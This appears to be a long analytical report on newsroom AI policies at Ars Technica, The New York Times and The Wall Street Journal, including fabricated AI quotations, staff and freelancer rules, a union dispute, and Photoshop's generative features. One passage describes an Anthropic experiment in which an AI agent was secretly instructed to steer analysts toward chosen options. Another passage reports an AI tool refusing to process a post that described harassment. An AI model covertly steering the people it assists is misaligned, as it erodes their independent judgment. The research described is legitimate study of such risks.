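The nearest parallel is an article that the technology site Ars Technica published on 13 February 2026 about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. The article quoted Shambaugh's blog as saying that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence isn't in the blog, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reported. Shambaugh said he had never spoken to the site and had not said or written the quotations.

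Ars Technica took the article down two days later. In his *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations fabricated and the episode "a serious failure of our standards". By the end of the month, Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who co-wrote the article, had lost his job. Harrison Dupré confirmed the dismissal in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, after the site changed Edwards's biography to the past tense.

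Edwards had taken full responsibility on Bluesky and said that his co-author had no role in the error. He had been working from bed with a fever. He wanted exact quotations from Shambaugh's new blog post for his outline, so he tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and somewhere in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he copied into the draft as a quotation without checking it against the blog post.

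Edwards's account differs slightly from Landymore's, in which the chatbot summarized Edwards's notes. Edwards says he gave it the original post. It still returned different words, so supplying the source text doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation. He could have caught the mistake by searching one web page for the sentence, an even easier check than the one Stevis-Gridneff could have made.

Both reporters were senior staff who wanted a source's actual words and trusted a tool's version of them. The other publication withdrew the whole article within two days and dismissed its reporter, while the Times replaced a paragraph after two and a half weeks and has disclosed no penalty. This contrast is better evidence of leniency at the Times than the contrast with Preston is, because the two reporters' mistakes are so alike.

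They differ, however. Ars Technica already banned unlabeled AI material, and it retracted an article about a man who had complained that the site misquoted him. It also never explained the dismissal, so other considerations may have played a part. Its creative director told readers that "the appropriate internal steps" were complete and that the site doesn't comment on personnel decisions.

### Ars Technica's rule on quotations

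Ars Technica published its reader-facing AI policy on 22 April, eight days after the Times ran the Poilievre quotation and before the Times corrected it. Under the policy, reporters may use approved AI tools to search datasets, summarize background documents and navigate large amounts of material. They must verify everything and tell their editors that they used AI. But they may not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarize" anything that the article then credits to a named person, and this covers paraphrases and descriptions of the person's views as well as direct quotations.

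The word "extract" means that the rule forbids what Edwards first set out to do, even if the tool had worked and every quotation had been exact. The Times's note implies a looser rule, under which a reporter may take a quotation from an AI tool if she checks it. Cyca asked the paper whether it permits AI-generated text in articles if someone has checked it for errors, and the spokesperson declined to answer.

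Under Ars Technica's rule, Stevis-Gridneff could have used an approved tool to find the video, but she would then have had to watch it and take the words from Poilievre himself. This takes a few minutes longer than copying the tool's version, but no longer than checking that version properly. It's also harder to skip by accident than checking an AI quotation, because a reporter has no quotation to print until they watch the video.

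The policy is less clear about transcripts. It lets reporters take quotations from transcripts they have reviewed, but doesn't specify whether software-generated interview transcripts count or whether reporters must also listen to the recording. Under a literal reading, Stevis-Gridneff could have argued that she had reviewed a transcript, because the tool presented its output as one. The ban on extracting quotations with AI should defeat that argument, but requiring reporters to check quotations against any existing recording would have settled the question.

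## The separate rules for staff and the union's objection

Stevis-Gridneff worked under looser AI rules than the ones Wessling sent to freelancers. The staff rules began with principles the Times adopted on 14 March 2024, which InPublishing reprinted in *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, the editorial director for AI initiatives, wrote that any newsroom use of generative AI must begin with facts the paper's journalists have vetted, and that editors must review the result. The principles also include the request to disclose "substantial use" of AI, but they don't list any forbidden uses.

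More practical rules followed in February 2025, after about a year of trials with a pilot group. The Times opened AI training to the newsroom and, as Semafor reported, approved a list of tools. The list included Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user uploads, and Echo, which the Times had built to summarize its own articles. The paper encouraged journalists to use AI to suggest edits, write headlines for search engines, think up interview questions and analyze their own documents. It told them not to have AI draft or significantly revise an article, enter other people's copyrighted material, or use AI to get around a paywall. It also barred them from publishing AI-generated images or videos, except in labeled demonstrations of the technology.

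One sample prompt in the training documents was "Can you revise this paragraph to make it tighter?" A freelancer who entered that prompt with her own draft and used the result would break both bans in the freelancer policy. Others were requests for summaries of a Shakespeare play and a federal government report, which were safe choices because neither is under copyright in the United States.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab thought most of these were fine uses, because a journalist can evaluate and refine the output. He would have skipped the prompt asking how often a Times podcast had mentioned AI, because language models were still terrible at counting.

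### New tools since 2025

Most of the known changes since then are to the tools. In *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit*, Nguyen (2025) describes several that he and his colleagues on the paper's AI team built. With one of them, Cheatsheet, a reporter loads police records or recordings of council meetings into a spreadsheet and runs a "recipe" that translates, summarizes or classifies them. Nguyen says it has helped with dozens of investigations, including one into China's misuse of American money meant for panda conservation.

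One recipe uses AI to extract quotations, which Ars Technica's policy prohibits. The Times allows this but labels the columns that AI has filled in, so that reporters know to check them.

Nguyen also suggests using Cheatsheet to extract and translate the text of social media posts about protests in Turkey. People generally own the copyright in their posts, so this seems to conflict with the 2025 ban on entering other people's copyrighted material. The Times may have relaxed that ban or made an exception for tools it controls, but Nguyen doesn't discuss this.

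By March 2026 staff also used Gemini "for a lot of stuff", according to Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the games team who co-chairs the Guild's AI subcommittee. Gemini is one of the products the freelancer policy prohibits. In *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, Aronow told The NewsGuild, the union's parent organization, that management was "pushing hard" for staff to use an AI assistant called Glean.

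In November 2026, the Times combined its tools for searching the archive, analyzing documents and checking the stylebook into one program, News Agent, according to *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). So staff now have an official AI tool for house style, one of the things Preston had asked his chatbot to fix.

None of this appears to have lifted the ban on drafting. Nguyen wrote in December 2025 that "we do not use A.I. to write articles". Aronow said in March that the paper wasn't generating text and putting it on the website "yet". The search summaries that Tani reported in August are generated text on the website, but they aren't articles, and the Times was showing them only to a small share of visitors.

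The table compares the staff rules of February 2025 with the freelancer rules that Pugliese and Harrison Dupré published in May 2026.

| Use | Staff, with approved tools | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Encouraged, including interview questions | Allowed if "high-level" and without entering any material |
| Summarizing documents | Encouraged for their own and Times documents; not for other people's copyrighted material | Forbidden for copyrighted work and anything meant for a Times story |
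| Search | Encouraged for research | Unclear; the prohibited products include Perplexity and Google AI Overviews |
| Editing | Allowed for suggestions and tightening; not for significant revision | Forbidden |
| Drafting | Forbidden for articles; allowed for headlines, summaries, quizzes and social media posts | Forbidden |
| Images | Analysis allowed; no publishing of AI images except labeled demonstrations | No AI-generated or AI-altered images; reporting on AI tools needs written approval |

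The rules for staff and freelancers are most alike on drafting articles and on images, and differ most on editing and documents. A freelancer with 3,000 pages of police records has to read them or search them by keyword, while a staff reporter can use Cheatsheet to sort them.

### Why the rules differ

The Times has confirmed that its rules for staff and freelancers differ but hasn't explained why. The closest it has come is a 2025 warning to staff that improper use of some unapproved tools could waive the paper's right to protect its sources and notes. The Times didn't apply this warning to freelancers, but it's easy to infer that the same concern extends to them, since they would mostly be using personal accounts.

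That would justify a strict ban on entering material into AI tools, but it doesn't explain why a staff reporter may publish a paragraph that AI has tightened and a freelancer may not.

Training and supervision are more likely explanations for the ban on AI output, though these are also inferences. The Times trained its staff in what to ask AI to do and what not to. It can't easily train someone who sends in one essay. An editor who sits near a reporter also knows how she usually writes and can ask how she produced a paragraph. But training and supervision didn't stop a bureau chief from publishing an invented quotation, so they can't fully justify the ban.

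The Times could presumably give its regular freelancers access to its own tools. That would solve the problem of personal accounts but open internal systems to people who write for competitors, and the paper may have decided that a flat ban was cheaper.

### The Guild's letter

The union complained that nobody could tell what the staff rules required, though they looked permissive from outside. On 7 April 2026, Aronow and two other members of the AI subcommittee, Parker Richards and Lydia DePillis, wrote to the publisher, the chief executive and the top editors, calling the paper's standards on AI "woefully inadequate".

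TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper’s AI Policies as ‘Woefully Inadequate’* quotes the Guild's main complaints. The Guild called the public guidelines "often unclear or open to interpretation" and said they put the burden on writers and editors instead of the company's leaders. It said the Times told employees to use AI "ethically" but gave "little guidance on what exactly that means". It also said the Times told employees to be transparent while often failing to disclose AI use in its own stories, and had at times credited AI with work that Guild members did. The Guild didn't identify any of those stories, so an outsider can't check the accusation.

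The letter opened with Preston's book review, which had become public a week earlier. The subcommittee argued that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not".

However, the review is a poor example of vague staff rules, because Preston was a freelancer and the Times readily decided that he had broken its standards. His case is better evidence that editors couldn't see what a contributor had done. The Poilievre article, which came out a week after the letter, would have been a much better example for the Guild, because it's unclear whether the staff rules allowed the search behind it.

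The letter didn't propose new rules. Aronow told Axios in an interview that the union wanted the contract to protect staff against AI use in performance reviews, require clearer disclosure of AI in the journalism, and limit the company's use of journalists' names, images and likenesses.

Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied to staff the same day. He agreed that strong standards would protect readers' trust, but objected to writing "AI restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years". The technology was changing so quickly, he wrote, that "we must remain flexible".

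### The contract dispute

The two sides had been arguing about this since January, when the Guild proposed a new AI section for its contract. According to TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*, the section would have required the Times to disclose AI use in stories and let journalists remove their bylines if the paper didn't. It would also have given staff 25 percent of the net revenue from licensing Times content to AI companies.

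Management crossed out the whole proposal. In February, it offered one paragraph setting up a committee to discuss generative AI, and tied the offer to its acceptance of the Guild's separate proposal on disability accommodations. The Guild accused management of "holding disability accommodations hostage". The Times replied that both texts resembled ones it had already agreed on with the Tech Guild, the union for its technology workers. Aronow pointed out that the newsroom already had an AI committee, which he co-chaired.

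The contract expired on 28 February. Around then, management made some concessions, promising not to create a digital replica of a journalist's image, voice or likeness without consent. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), management also addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews. On 16 April, Guild members brought newspapers stenciled "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" to a company meeting. At a session on 27 April, Aronow said, management rejected or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals, including one that required human oversight of any AI use. Dolnick and Seward had promised such oversight in 2024.

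At a rally in May, Jim Luttrell, who chairs the Guild's unit at the paper, said management agreed on what the protections should be but didn't want to "put it in a contract". A Times spokesperson blamed the union for the delay, saying it hadn't responded to the company's wage proposals in 225 days (Fox News' *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*).

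The day after the rally, the union filed two grievances and a labor charge for the Tech Guild, accusing the Times of using AI to monitor technology workers' performance. In *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), the NewsGuild of New York announced a separate charge that the Times had refused to give the newsroom's union information about AI. The Times disputed the grievances and said it would answer the Tech Guild's information request in due course, as it had with more than 80 others, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*.

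These are only accusations, but they are relevant to management's February offer. The technology workers already had the committee language that the newsroom had turned down, and they still ended up in a dispute over AI. Their contract did, however, let them file a grievance.

On 17 September 2026, Guild members protested over health care costs and AI outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala in Manhattan. They handed fliers to guests while a truck with a digital billboard showed messages about the dispute (Katz, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*, 2026). The Guild later said a police officer had warned protesters that they could be arrested if they entered a restricted area, and it accused management of trying to "silence" them (Katz, *NYT Guild Says Staffers Were Warned They Could Be Arrested*, 2026).

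Both issues were still unresolved on 26 September, according to *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* (Phillips, 2026), a Labor Heritage Foundation feature. There seems to have been no settlement by early December.

### Clear rules and binding rules

Lacey has a good case for flexibility. In early 2026 the Times built a tool for searching the Epstein files, and more than 100 of its journalists asked it about 4,500 questions between 9 February and mid-June, Abu-Fadel reports. The freelancer rules would have barred them from using it. Most journalists had not yet used a chatbot when the contract was negotiated in 2022, so the two sides could hardly have anticipated such a tool. Aronow also sees value in AI, but his best examples, such as measuring bomb craters in Gaza from satellite images, use an older kind of machine learning that a ban on generative AI wouldn't cover.

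The Guild is right that the rules are vague where it matters. A reporter may have AI tighten a paragraph but may not have it significantly revise an article. If she has it tighten all thirty paragraphs one at a time, she has probably broken the rule, but the Times hasn't said publicly how many paragraphs would be too many. A Times spokesperson made the limit less clear in March by telling TheWrap, in a statement about Preston, that the paper's objection to "reliance on A.I." applied to "staff journalists and freelance writers alike". "Reliance" must mean something more than use, since the paper encourages staff to use AI, but the spokesperson didn't define it.

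CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of research, found that newsroom policies on new technology tend to emphasize principles and often lack practical guidance. The Times has done somewhat better, because its training documents gave staff prompts to use. The Guild's letter criticized the public guidelines, which are much less detailed.

Lacey's argument is also about the contract, and it doesn't excuse unclear rules. Management could write more exact rules and change them six months later. It has already written a list of forbidden actions and products for freelancers without negotiating with anyone.

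A policy can't give staff a guarantee, because management can rewrite it at any time. That may be sensible for most uses of AI, but changing technology is an odd reason to keep human oversight out of a contract. Management may be more worried about who would interpret the promise. Axios notes that journalists at Politico won an arbitration case in 2025 over AI tools that they said violated Politico's editorial standards. "Oversight" could mean that an editor reads every AI-written summary, or that editors check a random sample, as they do when the Times evaluates its summarizing prompts. If the word were in a contract, an arbitrator might decide which meaning applied.

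The Times could clear up much of the vagueness without any of this if its sample prompts included a few that would break the rules.

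## The restriction on Photoshop 2027 for photographers

In November 2026 the Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments for now. Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in her department, emailed the instruction. It applies to version 28.0.0, which Adobe had released earlier that month, and to every later update. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, The Verge and the photography site PetaPixel reported the restriction on 24 November, and Times spokesperson Graham James confirmed it to both.

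Looram and Haner wrote that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that using them "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated" (quoted in Slashdot, *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features*, 2026). Metadata is information stored in the image file, such as the date and camera settings. The editors didn't name any feature, and nobody has identified a Times photograph that the software altered or mislabeled, so the restriction looks like a precaution.

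Adobe hadn't answered The Verge's questions when The Verge published its report. The restriction was still in force on 4 December, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026).

### Recorded and invented pixels

The Times has long kept photo editing to a minimum. It said in 2025 that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, though it may make small color adjustments to reproduce the scene accurately.

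These adjustments start from what the camera recorded. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its color and brightness. When a photographer brightens a picture, the software applies a formula to those numbers. A dark gray coat becomes lighter, but nothing new appears in the frame.

When a photographer uses generative AI to remove an object from a picture, the software has to make up what the object hid, based on the surrounding picture and patterns in its training images. Suppose a water bottle hides part of a senator's jacket in a 24-megapixel picture. The bottle covers 60,000 pixels, or 0.25 percent of the picture. If the photographer removes it, the rest of the picture stays as the camera recorded it, but the software will probably fill the gap with more dark cloth and perhaps a button, even if the real jacket had a campaign pin there.

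In version 28.0, the Remove tool also detects and removes an object's shadows, reflections and ripples, according to Adobe's release notes (2026). This can enlarge the area the software invents. If the bottle's shadow covers another 40,000 pixels, the software has to make up 100,000 pixels instead of 60,000. The removal is also harder for an editor to catch, because a leftover shadow is a good clue that something was removed.

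Long before generative AI, photographers could remove a bottle from a picture by copying cloth from elsewhere in the image. The Times's ban on retouching covers that too, so a careful photographer has little reason to use the Remove tool on an assignment. She is more likely to break the AI rule by accident, with a tool that looks like an ordinary correction.

This could easily happen with two lighting tools, Light and Relight. Adobe describes Light, which it added before version 28.0, as a way to fine-tune exposure, contrast and highlights. Relight, new in 28.0, adds up to three light sources to a picture. Adobe doesn't specify in its short descriptions whether Relight uses generative AI. Either way, lighting a face from the left when the sun was on the right would misrepresent the scene in a news photograph.

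Enlarging a picture is another such case. If a photographer crops to a face of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarges it to 400 by 400, the new picture has 160,000 pixels, but the camera recorded only 10,000. Ordinary enlargement blends neighboring pixels, which leaves the face soft, while generative enlargement fills in sharp detail. Adobe says its new upscaler will "preserve faces, textures, and other fine details", but it can't preserve eyelashes that the camera never captured. In a news photograph, a sharper face could lead readers to identify the wrong person.

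The National Newspaper Association's *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning* gives a more obvious example. If a photo of a family in New York is too narrow for the page, Photoshop can widen it by generating more buildings. A photographer who uses Photoshop this way knows that she is adding buildings to the photo.

### What the photographer can see

According to Brinsa, the Remove tool has had three modes since October 2024. The photographer can turn generative AI on, turn it off, or leave the tool on Auto, which may use generative AI in some areas of the picture and older methods in others. A photographer who leaves it on Auto can therefore use generative AI without having chosen to. Brinsa doesn't suggest that the tool prompted the restriction, since the email doesn't mention it.

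A tool's name doesn't always show that it uses generative AI, as Generative Upscale's does. Rotate Object turns a cut-out part of the picture into a 3D object that the user can view from other angles, so the software has to make up sides the camera didn't capture, though the name suggests a tool for straightening things. It uses Adobe's Firefly model, according to Videomaker's *Adobe releases major new updates for Photoshop and Lightroom*. Each use costs credits, which is one clue that the tool is generative.

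Adobe's Enhance edge feature refines selections around hair and fur with what the company calls "RGBA diffusion", which also removes stray color from the edges. Diffusion is the usual method behind AI image generators. Someone who selects a woman's hair to brighten it might not realize that the selection tool is also changing pixels.

The Verge warned that older automated selection tools may now count as part of Adobe's AI suite. But Adobe says in its FAQ on labeling that automatic AI labels apply only to generative tools, not to "traditional AI-powered features". The FAQ refers to "qualifying" generative tools without listing them. ahweber (2026) complained on Adobe's forum, in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage*: "What are all the tools, where are they?"

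This makes the freelancer policy, which bans images that AI has "modified or enhanced," much harder for photographers to follow than for writers. A photographer can get a generative edit by picking a familiar tool in Photoshop, while a writer usually has to open a chatbot and ask for help.

A photographer who uses Photoshop's generative tools may also break the ban on input. Photoshop can run generative processing on the user's computer or in the cloud, and cloud processing sends picture data to outside servers. Photoshop also lets users pick models from other companies, including Gemini, which the policy names as a prohibited product.

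### The label in the file

The labels use an open standard called C2PA, which records a file's origin and edits. When someone uses a qualifying generative tool, Adobe's programs attach a record that may include the program, the AI model and the time of use. The record may also show whether the image was wholly generated or modified with generative AI. Adobe cites new transparency laws in California and the European Union, and says users can't turn the record off.

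Brinsa tested this in Photoshop 2027. After he used Generative Fill, every JPEG, PNG and WebP file he exported contained the AI record, even though he had set both related preferences to "None". Photoshop showed a warning only at export, when the edit was already in the file. A BMP export did not contain the record because the format can't store it, but few photographers would send a newspaper a BMP.

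Deleting the edit may not help either. In reply to ahweber, D Fosse, one of the forum's designated experts, wrote that the mark is permanent even if the user later removes the AI-generated part. Ahweber thought the mark would then be inaccurate, like saying a box contains a ball after the ball has been taken out. Fosse's answer makes sense if the mark describes the file's history, but readers will take it as a description of the picture.

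The website that displays a photo also controls how the label appears. SK321 complained in *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill* (June 2024) that Instagram was putting that label on real photographs after small fixes, such as removing a blemish or extending a background. Meta, which owns Instagram, changed the wording to "AI info" that July. In September it moved the label into a menu for images it detected as AI-edited, but kept it visible on those it detected as AI-generated.

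A "Made with AI" label under a Times photograph of a bombed hospital would help anyone who wanted to deny the bombing, so the editors have good reason to worry about labels even when the AI edit was trivial. They also have reason to worry about edits that change what a photograph shows, a separate problem that removing the label wouldn't fix.

The Times has otherwise supported such records. Its parent company was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that also includes Adobe, and in 2021 its researchers built a prototype that traced a news photo from the camera through Photoshop to publication. According to Brinsa, PetaPixel reported that the paper still supports this kind of metadata. Photographers can choose to record their full editing history, which could help them prove a picture is genuine.

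### Does banning a version work?

Brinsa thinks the Times was right to restrict Photoshop by version. A photographer on deadline can check a version number in five seconds, without knowing how any tool works. A list of forbidden tools would be more precise, but the Times would have to revise it whenever Adobe updated the program.

The rule is easy to follow, but it has less effect than it appears to. Photoshop 2026, which the Times still allows, also has Rotate Object, generative editing from text prompts, and a Remove tool with an Auto mode. Adobe began rolling out the automatic labels in August, before Photoshop 2027 existed. In November, a professional photographer using Photoshop 2026 reported that Instagram had labeled his clients' photos as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files.

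A missing label doesn't prove much either. Adobe acknowledges in its release notes that a bug in versions 27.2 to 27.7 could leave the label off AI-generated content in non-English editions of Photoshop. An editor who relied on labels could have suspected an innocent photographer and missed a generated image made in the Portuguese edition.

It's unclear why the Times started the ban at version 28.0. Its editors may have found a problem with a new feature, or they may only want time to test the release. The phrase "for now" fits either explanation. Photographers still have to avoid generative tools in the older version, and the ban on Photoshop 2027 doesn't help them recognize those tools.

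In 2015, the photography contest World Press Photo compared entries with the original RAW files, which hold the camera's data before any editing. It disqualified 20 percent of the entries in the second-to-last round, The Verge reported in *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015). Michele McNally, who chaired the jury and was then the Times's director of photography, said the jury had been flexible about toning (changes to brightness and contrast) but could not accept processing that "blatantly added or removed elements of the picture".

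This test depends on the finished picture, so the photographer's choice of tool doesn't matter. The jury would have rejected the picture with the senator's bottle missing whether someone had painted over the bottle or removed it with AI. Some entrants had hidden objects with ordinary toning, by turning parts of the picture completely black, and a newspaper that checked only for generative AI would miss this.

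Comparing files takes time, though, and small invented details in an enlarged face are hard to spot. The Times could reasonably ask for the RAW file when a picture is important or looks suspicious, much as an editor can ask a writer for her drafts. In 2015, Reuters instead stopped accepting photographs made from RAW files. Like the Times's restriction, that rule was easy to check but also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong.

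### The cost to photographers

Subscribers can stay on Photoshop 2026 at no extra cost because Adobe lets them install older versions, but they can't buy a permanent copy and stop paying. A photography plan costs $239.88 a year (Thacker, 2026), so a freelancer who works only for the Times is paying partly for a release she can't use.

Keeping the old version is the bigger nuisance. Adobe's installer removes Photoshop 2026 by default when it adds Photoshop 2027, so a photographer who doesn't change that setting has to reinstall the old version before her next assignment. If she does change it, she can keep both and use the new one for weddings or advertising, but she has to remember which one she has open.

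She may also miss bug fixes. Version 28.0 fixed a bug that stopped Photoshop 27.10 from loading some Lightroom images after noise reduction, which news photographers often need for pictures taken in poor light. Adobe maintains a long-term version of Photoshop 2026, but it's unclear from its notes whether that version has the same fix. Adobe was still updating Photoshop 2025 in August 2026, so Photoshop 2026 will probably remain usable well into 2027, though the Times can't rely on it indefinitely.

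The photographer Marco Secchi is more concerned about trust. In *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027*, Secchi (2026) writes that a picture editor who asks what he changed should get a straight answer, which he finds difficult to give if the software made a decision he didn't know about. A photographer could honestly but wrongly tell the Times that she had used no generative AI, then look like a liar when an editor found the label.

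Some photographers wanted a simpler program well before the restriction. Palmer (2025), a photojournalist for nearly 40 years, asked Adobe executives for versions of Photoshop and Lightroom without generative AI, like the company's older products. In *Big Tech Needs to Give Photographers an AI-Free Version of Photoshop*, he called his proposal "Photoshop Neutral" and argued that a tool to edit images, "not fabricate them", might help rebuild public trust. Adobe instead added more generative tools to Photoshop 2027. After the Times's email, Foley (2026) asked in *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe* whether the company would at least provide a switch for these tools.

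Photographers can already hide the switch to Photoshop's AI Assisted Editor, a simplified mode for editing with text prompts, but hiding it doesn't change how the tools in the main editor work. A useful setting would have to disable every generative feature, including the generative part of the Remove tool's Auto mode, and keep them all off after updates. People could still fake pictures by hand, but the Times could tell photographers to use that one setting, and they could keep their software up to date.

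## The Wall Street Journal's defense of an AI-written op-ed

The Times forbids its freelancers to let AI write or edit any part of their work. In August 2026 Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor of *The Wall Street Journal*, defended a contributor's use of AI on an op-ed and saw nothing wrong with it.

The contributor was Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor who used to run the hedge fund Duquesne Capital. On Monday, 24 August, the Journal published his "Let the Bond Market Speak", which criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for buying back long-term government bonds. Buying bonds pushes up their price, which lowers the yield investors earn. Druckenmiller thought the Treasury should let the market set yields. The piece drew extra attention because he had worked with Bessent under George Soros and had been something of a mentor to him.

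Readers also noticed the prose, which included the sentence "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management". The economist Claudia Sahm posted a Pangram result that classified the whole text as AI. When a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it on Tuesday, he replied "of course I used AI", according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator for math problems. But he denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions, an account that Pangram's score doesn't rule out.

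In a statement the same day, Gigot said the Journal asks whether a contributor's article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. He added that nobody could doubt this was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. According to Nover's *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (2026), the Journal said the op-ed hadn't broken its policies, and it told readers nothing about AI before or after the admission. Harrison Dupré's *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) treats this as permission for opinion contributors to use AI without disclosing it.

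### Gigot's argument

Gigot then wrote a column about the criticism. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quoted the column at length. Gigot argues that readers of an op-ed want the contributor's argument, which is valuable because of the contributor's expertise and public standing, and that the contributor stands behind it. He concludes that it matters little where the wording came from.

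He supports this by noting that newspapers already accept op-eds from the many politicians and chief executives who employ speechwriters or "hire a Beltway writing shop", and he asks how different such help is from having AI streamline an essay. He suspects that Druckenmiller had staff help with his earlier op-eds for the Journal.

Gigot's other example is weaker. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he mentions the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, who has said that she uses AI as a sounding board. That is different from publishing an op-ed whose wording came partly from a chatbot, and even the Times lets its freelancers do some brainstorming with AI.

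Gigot doesn't apply the argument to his own staff. Their work must be original, and they may not let AI draft a column or editorial, because readers need to know that the staff aren't "subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. He treats outside contributors differently because they aren't professional writers, and because part of the pleasure of reading a columnist such as Holman Jenkins is his idiosyncratic style.

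Those reasons explain why staff should write their own prose, but the word "ideas" is a problem for Gigot. If a columnist gives up some of her ideas by letting AI draft her column, an investor who does the same presumably does too. Gigot could answer that Druckenmiller had formed his views on financial markets over decades, while a columnist often works out what she thinks as she writes. That's a fair answer for this op-ed, but it would be a poor one for a contributor who had only recently started to consider his subject.

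The Journal's newsroom, which is separate from Gigot's section, has its own standards. It uses generative AI for data investigations, summaries and translations, and says a journalist reviews such work before publication. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the paper's union worried about the precedent Gigot had set.

### Can someone else supply the words?

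Gigot's first premise depends on an argument staying the same when a machine puts it into words. Elizabeth Spiers, who contributes to the Times's opinion section and teaches op-ed writing, disagrees in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*. She thinks that people work out complex ideas through language, so a writer who hands the wording to AI also hands over "the architecture of an argument". Livingstone's essay about her abortion, which became more complicated as she wrote it, is an example of what a writer can lose.

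It's less clear that Druckenmiller lost much. Spiers herself calls his argument the long-held consensus on Wall Street, so he almost certainly believed it before he used a chatbot. That may not be true of the details. One passage considers the 30-year bond trading at 5.5 percent and concludes "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Readers could reasonably assume that a famous investor had thought about the 5.5 percent figure. If the chatbot picked it and he let it stand, the passage is worth much less to them, even though he agrees with the general point.

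He might not be able to say which details were his. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, doubts that people can reliably tell, and discusses an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Analysts had to recommend whether to continue a hypothetical farming program, with an AI agent helping them on the data. The researchers had secretly programmed the agent to favor one option on each of four judgment calls, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per acre or per dollar. The agent made the best case for the favored options without lying about the results. Requarth thinks the findings apply to other expert work, including op-eds. That's plausible, but the agent had hidden instructions to push particular choices, and an investor with decades of opinions about bonds is probably harder to steer than an analyst new to a made-up farming program.

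Druckenmiller's calculator comparison doesn't support his case. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* points out that a calculator can't decide which assumptions go into a financial model. Choosing what to assume and which objection to answer is a large part of making an argument in an op-ed.

### Does a signature make it his?

Druckenmiller told NOTUS, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." Three weeks earlier, the Times columnist Bret Stephens had rejected this kind of defense in *I'm Begging You* (2026), telling readers not to pretend that editing an AI's first draft "somehow makes it your own". They are partly talking about different things, because Druckenmiller can take responsibility for sentences he didn't write, as politicians do with speeches, without being their author.

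Responsibility also matters only after someone has found a problem. Alex Preston put his name on his Times book review and was just as responsible for it. The review would have failed Gigot's test because its verdict on the novel was Christobel Kent's, not an original argument. But Preston's signature didn't help anyone discover this, and a reader had to notice the match. Kate Gilgan's "Modern Love" essay would easily pass the test, since nobody doubts that she was telling her own story. The Times's freelancer policy forbids both pieces.

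Gigot was confident that the op-ed was Druckenmiller's real opinion because the paper had known him for many years. If a nurse Gigot doesn't know sends in an op-ed about hospital staffing that reads like chatbot prose, he has no earlier articles or public record of her views to compare it with, so he has more reason to reject it than he would with a famous investor. His rule therefore favors people he already knows, even if he applies it honestly.

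Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, argues more broadly that society excuses AI use by the powerful and punishes it in everyone else. Some of her examples don't show this well, because the people involved had done something worse than Druckenmiller. Preston had reused another critic's words, and Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI contained fabricated quotations. The novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade are better examples. They lost lucrative book deals after readers accused them of using AI, though neither had admitted it or made an obvious error.

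Ricardo Hausmann's case is a closer comparison. Hausmann, a Harvard professor, wrote a column on President Trump's tariffs for the *Financial Times* earlier in August. After readers questioned the prose, the paper stated in a note that AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it, and that its code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process". Hausmann is well known too, and shortening a draft seems a milder use than Druckenmiller's, so the papers' rules explain the different outcomes better than the men's fame does.

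Requarth reports that Santiago Schnell, the Dartmouth provost whose Washington Post column Pangram had flagged, defended himself much as Druckenmiller did, saying that he develops the ideas and decides what appears in the final text. Schnell later resigned after a Dartmouth investigation. But he also faced allegations about his scholarly work, and a university holds a provost who writes about AI cheating to a different standard from an investor's.

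### The comparison with ghostwriters

The media critic Dan Kennedy dislikes AI writing, but in *AI commentaries are an abomination* he asks whether it is any worse than the ghostwriting that op-ed pages have long accepted. Staff members or consultants write many of the op-eds credited to officials, executives and nonprofit leaders. The credited author talks to the ghostwriter and approves the result, and readers never learn that someone else wrote it.

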